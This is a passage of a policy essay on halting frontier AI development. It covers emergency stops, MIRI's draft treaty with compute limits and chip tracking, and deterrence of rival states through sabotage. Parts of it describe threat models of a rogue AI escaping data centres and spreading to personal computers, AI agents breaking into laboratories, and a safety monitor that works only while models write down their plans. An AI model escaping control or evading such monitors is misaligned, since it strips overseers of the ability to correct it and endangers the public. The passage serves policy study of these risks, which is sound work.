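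Governments should list in advance the essential services that may keep using AI during an emergency, and the older, well-tested models they may use. These models could run on separate chips with limited network access. Companies would lobby hard to get their services onto the list, and each addition would create another place where a dangerous model could run undetected.

Barnett and colleagues also consider what governments could do if a rogue AI had already left the data centres. Investigators might trace it by its internet addresses or by text it had written. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check customers' identities more strictly to stop the AI from buying computing power or hiring people. Fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains could limit the damage.

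If the AI has spread widely among personal computers, the remaining options include shutting down parts of the power grid, cyber weapons, and electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics across a wide area. Barnett and colleagues are unsure that these measures would work, and the measures could kill many people by disabling hospitals and water supplies. The size of today's models makes them somewhat harder to spread this way. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model needs about 336 gigabytes of memory, more than ten home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each can hold. A smaller model trained to imitate it could spread much more easily.

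### Why a stop might fail

The legal trigger, "serious and immediate danger", may not cover every dangerous training run. It fits a model that is attacking a hospital, but a training run may be dangerous because of what the finished model could do in three months, and a court could decide that this danger is not immediate. Lawmakers could address this by allowing a short pause on reasonable suspicion and requiring stronger evidence to extend it.

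A power this broad is also open to political abuse. A president could use it against a company that had criticised the government, or refuse to use it against a friendly one. Either would be hard to prove because the evidence would be secret. The advocacy group ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model. If that procedure worked like Britain's emergency regulations, with a fixed expiry date and a prompt vote by the legislature, a politically motivated stop would be harder to sustain. But a stop of a few weeks might still ruin a company's product launch, and the procedure would not make an unwilling president act.

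Controls that nobody has tested are likely to fail when they are needed. A generator may start automatically, a key may open more copies than the staff thought, or the one person who can authorise a shutdown may be on a plane. Regulators could require unannounced drills on real clusters and measure the time from the alert to the fall in power. The developer would lose some computing time in each drill, but at $300,000 an hour for 100,000 chips, four two-hour drills a year would cost only $2.4 million.

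Copies of the weights held elsewhere are harder to deal with. A thief, a foreign cloud company or a customer with its own installation could keep running the model after the developer shut down all its machines. An American order might not bind a foreign company, and enforcing it abroad would require agreements with other governments. If the developer had already published the weights, a stop could keep the developer from improving the model, but others could still run it.

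The procedure can also start too late. In July, OpenAI's security alarm went off nine days after the break-in began, so a 30-minute deadline that started with that alarm would have achieved little. The newer monitor should give much earlier warning, but only as long as models keep writing down their plans.

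## Keeping a full shutdown in force

A full shutdown, or Plan S, would have to last for years or decades, while an emergency stop might last a few weeks. Governments would have to detect secret projects, restrict research, and keep the agreement in force through changes of leadership and disputes over other issues.

### Why MIRI wants such a low limit

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

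*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a later MIRI proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, and that preventing superintelligence therefore "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". MIRI wants governments to set the limit well below any level that might be dangerous, because a limit that is too low would lose them some useful models, but they may not get a chance to correct one that is too high.

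MIRI also wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to police small groups of chips all over the world. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

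### What the draft treaty would ban

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI set out detailed terms in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft has four rules for training:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
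- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them.

Scher and colleagues use FLOP as a stand-in for capability, and their numbers are guesses that negotiators could change. A central technical body could also allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

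The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that oversees this body, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later. The body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China halt without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

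### Where the chips would go

The treaty would require owners to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller groups could move their chips into a monitored site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to do this and would then update their lists of chips every 90 days.

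The draft also includes a timetable for finding the chips, starting with the largest groups. The times below assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is fast for an H100.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
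| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For chip groups of every size except the largest, inspectors would register the chips at about the time the group could first finish a banned run, or slightly earlier. The schedule is sensible, though it gives the smallest groups much longer than the treaty's 120-day deadline.

As under Plan A, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could cap worldwide production so that no country built up a stockpile and then left. Members normally could not sell chips to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join. Members would need the Council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years after a country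 leaves.

Companies could still use monitored chips to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

### How countries would enforce it

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The other country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

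If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the violating country to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A country could also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, but they would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

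Challenge inspections require consensus on the Council, which is a serious weakness. The Council's only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would still have its own intelligence services and full access to the technical body's data, and a refusal would itself be suspicious. But a country refused an inspection would have to choose between tolerating a possible violation and acting alone.

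Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to surrender or disable their larger groups of chips and their advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

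### Limiting research

A compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of ordinary progress. Their treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train models outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop specialised AI for purposes such as medicine, robotics and climate modelling.

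Forbidden research is harder to detect than forbidden data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help and ranks whistleblowers and intelligence services as the most promising for finding secret projects. Governments could offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers might also need asylum for themselves and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its inspectors to do with staff.

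Known AI companies would be easier to check. An AI system could read all their code and report to inspectors only whether it found forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the system saw all the code and that nobody could trick it. Full-time auditors could also work inside the companies, much as American nuclear inspectors have worked at power plants since 1978.

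Another useful check would be to review every sizeable training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A group might discover a better algorithm in secret, but it would risk exposure by using it on a large, declared cluster. An unexplained rise in models' test scores would also be a reason to investigate.

These checks would miss some early research. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

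Fairly few people could do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the total number of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands. If the work became a crime, he expects the effort devoted to it to fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

If effort fell to 10 per cent of its current level and progress slowed in proportion, ten years of the shutdown would bring as much algorithmic progress as one year does now. Current estimates of a year's progress range from threefold to sixtyfold, so a result that takes 16 chips two years today would take them between 12 days and eight months after those ten years. The treaty would gain a great deal of time, but it would still have to lower its limits.

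AI systems that can do research are a more serious problem. Until recently, a secret project needed both chips and rare experts. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. Inspectors would have to check what work models were doing on monitored chips or allow only approved models to run on them, and neither method is reliable yet.

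This makes the treaty's permission to keep running existing models look outdated. In August 2025 it was reasonable to think those models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. A shutdown starting in 2027 would probably have to restrict some uses of the newest models as well as the training of their successors.

### How much a secret project could do

The 1.5 per cent of existing chips that governments would fail to trace, on the estimate in Astral Codex Ten, sounds small, but Scher and colleagues note that the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips. As an illustration, suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and a single project controls all the missing ones. At the same speed per chip as in the table above, it would need this long to complete a run:

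| Share missed | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6 days | 1.6 years |

The top row is a worst case, since the missing chips would probably be spread among many owners, each with a small number. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence services could find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But they estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the starting count would be very uncertain.

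A banned run is also only one step towards superintelligence. A secret project would need many experiments, years of work and staff who kept quiet. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo expects such a project to fall behind the open companies under Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that, in that scenario, a secret project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to succeed.

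Under a full shutdown, the secret project would have no open companies to keep up with, so it could take much longer and still come first. But it could not copy the latest research that open companies would have to publish under Plan A.

Kokotajlo's argument still supports a shutdown, because if a small cluster is dangerous, an open race on all the world's chips is more dangerous. Suppose the whole industry would need two years to build superintelligence, and that a project's speed rises with the square root of its compute. A secret project with 1 per cent of the chips would work at a tenth of the speed and need 20 years. The shutdown would gain 18 years even if nobody found the project. If governments had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, the project would have only about a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden for the full 20 years.

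These assumptions could easily be too optimistic. A lucky discovery might cut the 20 years to five, and AI systems doing research on hidden chips might speed up the project as they improved. A shutdown meant to last for decades would therefore need inspections that kept improving.

### How long the option will last

Governments might prefer to wait for clearer evidence of danger before ordering a halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines which changes could make a halt impossible by then, and how hard each would be to undo.

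| Change | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|
| Algorithms need far less compute | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Chips spread too widely to track, or many more factories make them | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train strong models across many small sites | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or more countries reach the frontier | Difficult |
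| Companies gain political influence, or states refuse inspections | Possible |

Several of these changes are already under way. AI companies continue to publish research on training across separate sites, the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and developers are trying to automate their own research.

Barnett gives no date by which the option would disappear and thinks there may be no clear sign that it has. Estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how soon that could happen. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the highest estimate of progress, the same drop would take just over a year. Once the requirement is that low, sixteen unmonitored chips could train such a model in two years, which would be hard to prevent even under a strictly enforced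 treaty.

Governments can keep a shutdown possible without committing to one. Barnett suggests they track chips now, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. He also wants location checks in new chips. These measures would cost far less than a halt, and Plan A would need most of them too.

### Would a halt last?

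The AI Futures Project mainly objects that Plan S would break down. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its view, an agreement would become unstable over time, so AI has to keep advancing and people have to see some benefit. In the project's *Plan A*, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier as AI improves slowly. Americans receive a rapidly growing payment from the resulting wealth, which gives voters a reason to support the deal. The main benefit of a full shutdown would be avoiding a disaster, and voters might come to doubt that the disaster was ever likely.

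If the agreement collapsed, the race could resume with all the chips that companies had kept for inference and the algorithms discovered in the meantime. The treaty's cap on chip production would reduce this compute overhang but not remove it. At the speeds above, 100,000 existing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 12 days.

History offers some support to both sides. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea, which left the treaty, has them too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. Agreements between rivals can clearly last for decades. The world has also survived the four additional nuclear powers, but a shutdown could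 not be allowed to fail even once if MIRI is right that the world would not survive a superintelligence.

Even a small yearly chance of collapse adds up. An agreement with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 20 years is 82 per cent.

How long a full shutdown would need to last depends on the problem it is meant to solve. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. They also want strong protections against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

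Plan A relies on increasingly capable AIs to help with this research. Scher and colleagues call this reliance an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Researchers would also need to trust or control the systems before learning from them how to do so.

Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it could still help by leading to a shutdown. If people were unusually competent and lucky, they might notice the warning signs and switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". He worries that they would press on instead. The two plans also begin similarly. MIRI's staged version of its treaty starts with American and Chinese declarations, shared information about data centres and research into verification, so governments could take those steps before choosing between the plans.

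Whether a shutdown is safer than Plan A depends roughly on how likely the shutdown is to last and how risky Plan A is. Suppose a shutdown that lasts long enough leaves a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one that collapses leads to a race with a 75 per cent risk, the figure the AI Futures Project used in an example of going at full speed. Kokotajlo puts the risk under Plan A at about 15 per cent. To match that, a shutdown would need an 86 per cent chance of lasting. But someone who shares Soares's doubts might put the risk under Plan A at 50 per cent, and then a shutdown would need only a 36 per cent chance.

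The dispute is therefore as much about alignment as about treaties. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, Plan A is probably the better choice, since few agreements between rivals are 86 per cent likely to hold for several decades. But Kokotajlo advocates the plan, and the estimate applies only if governments adopt it, which its authors think unlikely.

### Dismantling the chip industry

Some critics of Plan A suggest that governments make the collapse of a shutdown less dangerous by destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. If the agreement later failed, nobody could resume the race immediately.

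ASML of the Netherlands is a bottleneck for the chip industry because it is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to rebuild the supply chain. That would give other countries plenty of time to notice and respond.

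A full shutdown would take away the AI services people already use, which MIRI's treaty tries to preserve. At about $30,000 each, 20 million chips would be worth $600 billion, not counting the factories. Some of the equipment that makes AI chips also makes advanced chips for phones and other computers. Governments could stop AI chip production and let the rest continue, but destroying the lithography machines would also end production of the phone chips that depend on them.

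Dismantling the industry would also make any hidden chips more valuable. In the earlier example, a secret project with 100,000 chips would have half a per cent of the world's supply. If everyone else destroyed their chips, the project would have almost all of those left, and other countries would have no comparable AI systems to defend themselves with.

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling but chose monitoring, because they think inspections would work if governments were willing to enforce them. A compromise would be to stop making AI chips but leave the existing ones in use. Chips typically last only a few years, so the supply would shrink gradually and the economy would have time to adjust. This seems better than immediate destruction, unless inspectors find they cannot keep track of the chips.

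### What a shutdown would cost

The greatest loss from a shutdown could be the medicine and other discoveries that more advanced AI would have produced. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would result in 120 million deaths that could have been prevented. That is 1.5 per cent of the world's population, so counting only lives, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. MIRI's supporters think it would reduce the risk by far more. People who consider superintelligence distant or harmless would see no benefit to offset the deaths.

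Investors would lose money too, because companies have built data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Allowing inference would preserve some of the companies' income. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take control of chips through its power to seize private property for public use, but it would have to compensate the owners. The United States would also give up its lead in AI, a loss that China would not share.

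The monitoring would reach well beyond data centres. Governments would track where AI researchers worked, question them about their projects, and perhaps require monitoring software on their work computers. Scher warns that officials could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. He and his colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because the first obedient superintelligence could end up under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is not, governments would have gained new powers over scientists for no good reason.

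Many opponents also say rivals would cheat, so honest countries would bear these losses while dishonest ones moved ahead. MIRI replies that a government would be much less likely to cheat if its leaders believed superintelligence would kill them and their families too. That may be true, but each government would also have to be confident that its rival's leaders shared this belief. Inspections can provide some of that confidence. An agreement would be most at risk if one side came to think it could control a superintelligence.

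## Threatening sabotage without an agreement

A government that cannot get a rival to sign a treaty could still try to stop the rival's training runs by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) argued in March 2025 that powerful states will make such threats anyway. They think the threats could keep everyone from racing to superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because the victim could always destroy the attacker in return.

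MAIM can operate without any agreement. MIRI's draft treaty would also permit attacks on data centres, and Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new ones, but in both cases the governments would have agreed on the rules first.

### Why states might sabotage a rival

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. Suppose one country automates AI research and pulls far ahead. If it keeps control of the resulting superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including the leading country's allies. Other states are in danger either way and cannot rely on a promise that the leading country will use its power peacefully, so they have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A country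 that expects this has a reason not to start.

The argument combines a prediction that states will behave this way with a recommendation that they make the resulting standoff more stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the country that falls behind. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence at about 70 per cent. In that case, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

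0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes matter. Putting each step at 80 per cent would double the result to 51 per cent.

The first step is open to doubt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the attacker could not test its attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys or keep its weapons off computer networks. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans lead and then copy them. In that case, sabotage would be counterproductive for China, but spying would be very useful.

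Hendrycks and Schmidt's argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months could grow too large for rivals to close by copying. But Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a Chinese government that wrongly feared American domination could still attack.

### The escalation ladder and other safeguards

A state could begin by covertly degrading a rival's training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical sabotage of data centres or their power supplies, and finally missile strikes. It might also threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects vulnerable to most of this. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

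Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would declare an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe, so that a rival knew what to expect and could back down early. Companies would build data centres away from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would avoid fortifying the data centres so heavily that rivals saw no way to disrupt them. Each side would also let the other see more of its AI work, eventually through location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

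Some of these measures make an attack more tempting. Mueller notes that placing possible targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable. Moving data centres to the desert has the opposite effect, since an attacker could expect a milder response. A government also cannot protect its AI industry as well as possible while leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. The US government would have to persuade private companies to leave their property exposed.

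Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival opened its laboratories, but the rival would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

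Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would probably prefer some mutual visibility to an all-out race, and that deterrence would give them a reason to develop verification. This could plausibly lead to a treaty, but it helps less in the early years, when states would be making threats without reliable ways to check on each other. Many of the verification methods described earlier are still years from being ready.

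### Where to draw the line, and who could see it

In nuclear deterrence, the trigger is simple: a country may own nuclear weapons, but everyone understands that launching them will bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent trigger. A developer can use a tactic known as salami slicing, advancing in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

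Hendrycks proposes a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond. Talks could make the line clearer over time, and if they failed, a state could use a mild act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far.

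The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because millions of people would notice a blackout within minutes, whereas a company could automate its research without anyone outside noticing. MIRI adds that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, and that a model built to program better will probably also be better at AI research. A state that waited for full automation would act about as late as possible.

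MIRI would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies and satellites could detect these far more easily. But a state would then be threatening to attack ordinary industrial projects, including data centres that only serve customers, long before anyone had built a dangerous model.

Even a clear red line helps only if the rival sees in time that it has been crossed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that spies would notice in time. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, in countries trying hard to mislead them. The spying could also raise tensions, because the information needed to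 judge a rival's progress is often enough to help copy it.

MIRI warns that an intelligence explosion might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, which would be plenty of time to do both. The AI Futures Project guesses that going from automated research to superintelligence would take a few months to a year, near the short end of that range. That would leave time for a cyberattack that was already prepared, but perhaps not for several rounds of threats, talks and gradually stronger sabotage.

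Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. But a doctrine of sabotage requires governments to act on what they see, so it makes their observation errors matter more.

### Who did it

A government would normally know which country had launched a nuclear attack on it, but it might never find out who had corrupted a training run. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers, or might even carry out the sabotage without clear orders from any state. Mueller argues that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous, though attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage.

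Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution. A company that expects someone to wreck its project has a reason not to start it, no matter who that is. This reasoning holds for the threat as a whole, but it conflicts with their argument that mild sabotage can serve as a warning. If engineers think a failed run was a software fault, or blame the wrong country, they miss the warning.

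The Hugging Face attack shows how easily this could happen. Its source remained unknown for four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether Washington had ordered it.

### Whether sabotage would work

Even a damaged nuclear arsenal is a terrible threat, since a few warheads can destroy a city. Damage to an AI project is easier to undo, because engineers who notice interference can return to an earlier checkpoint. MIRI therefore expects covert sabotage to cause delays. In two series of tabletop exercises that a MIRI analyst took part in, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

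Missiles do more lasting damage, but they would have to hit many targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he made with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney argues, on the other side, that compute is still quite concentrated and that moving it to protected sites would take a frontrunner a lot of time and money.

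The RAND analysts also doubted that losing a project would be much of a deterrent, since a country that gives in to the threat loses the project anyway. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let *G* be the gain from winning the race, *C* the cost of the project, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *E* the further harm a country suffers when it does. Racing is a bad bet only if:

*C* + *q* × *E* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

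Suppose *G* is 100 and *C* is 1. If the attacker destroys only the AI project, *E* is zero, and sabotage must succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to deter the race. If the attack leads to a war whose harm equals the gain from dominance, *E* is 100, and sabotage needs to succeed only about half the time. MIRI gives no numbers but similarly thinks MAIM would probably have to threaten much wider harm to be effective, which would make it far more dangerous.

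Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined country. The country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would have better grounds for stronger action. This is a reasonable defence of a policy meant to buy time, but such a policy would achieve much less than one that deterred every country from racing.

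### Whether a government would dare

Sabotage could provoke the kind of war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. A missile strike would be riskier. Delaney notes in his later review that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead until it landed. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

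Another obstacle is that most governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre in a rival's territory as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think cyber agencies need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, because such work is already their job.

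The most believable threats are therefore the ones that would do the least damage. Governments probably would hack one another's laboratories, but a laboratory can often recover from that. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would do more damage, but governments are much less likely to do it. Better computer security could worsen this problem by removing the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missile threats, a "dangerously unstable situation".

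A state with weak defences might also fear that it would soon lose the ability to sabotage others. Barnett and Scher note that a stable arrangement requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. A state about to lose either might attack while it still could.

### Judging a rival's runs from outside

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, so that they don't attack data centres that only serve customers. A domestic licensing agency would have to make the same judgement, but it would have much better evidence because it could demand logs, test checkpoints and question engineers. A foreign government has satellite images, intercepted messages and perhaps a few informants, any of which might be part of a deception.

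Even full access is not always enough. OpenAI overlooked the warning signs in its own records before the July attack. A foreign spy who had stolen the same records could easily have missed the signs too, or mistaken the agents' behaviour for a deliberate weapons programme.

Arnold describes how each kind of error could lead to disaster. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was about to pull ahead, and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or the United States might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. Each government would also know that the other was making these guesses. If Beijing thought Washington was about to attack, it would have a reason to attack first, and Washington would know that too.

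In the licensing example, about four of the 200 runs over ten years were dangerous. Suppose an intelligence service recognises dangerous runs as well as the domestic agency did and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the safe ones, a quarter of the agency's rate. It would raise about 13 alarms in the decade, about 10 of them false, and could still miss a dangerous run.

Leaders could demand stronger evidence before acting. If they attacked after one alarm in five, chosen roughly at random, they would on average make about two unjustified attacks in the decade and stop fewer than one of the four dangerous runs. They would do better if they could tell which alarms to believe, but they lack that skill. A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers, whereas the same kind of mistake by a licensing agency costs a company money.

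Governments could make fewer mistaken attacks by acting only on very strong evidence, such as a defector's account of fully automated research supported by intercepted data, but they would then miss more of the dangerous projects. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared that frightened governments would instead attack on weaker evidence, leaving the world with a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

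### What earlier attacks achieved

Stuxnet, the best-known act of digital sabotage, was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making them spin at the wrong speeds. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's operators did not realise for some time that they were under attack, but MIRI estimates that the worm affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium.

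In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to America's use of force against Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes badly damaged the main sites, but American officials disagreed about whether they had set Iran back by months or years, and international inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. By the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were fighting a larger war against Iran. Unlike a state attacking American or Chinese AI, they had spent decades watching a programme with a few well-known sites, and their target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

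During that war, on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's sites. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires did further harm in some places. The outages affected banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

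The disruption seemed local and limited at first, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. But in September, Amazon said it could not restore the data and equipment in one of its three UAE zones, and its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage at several sites (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

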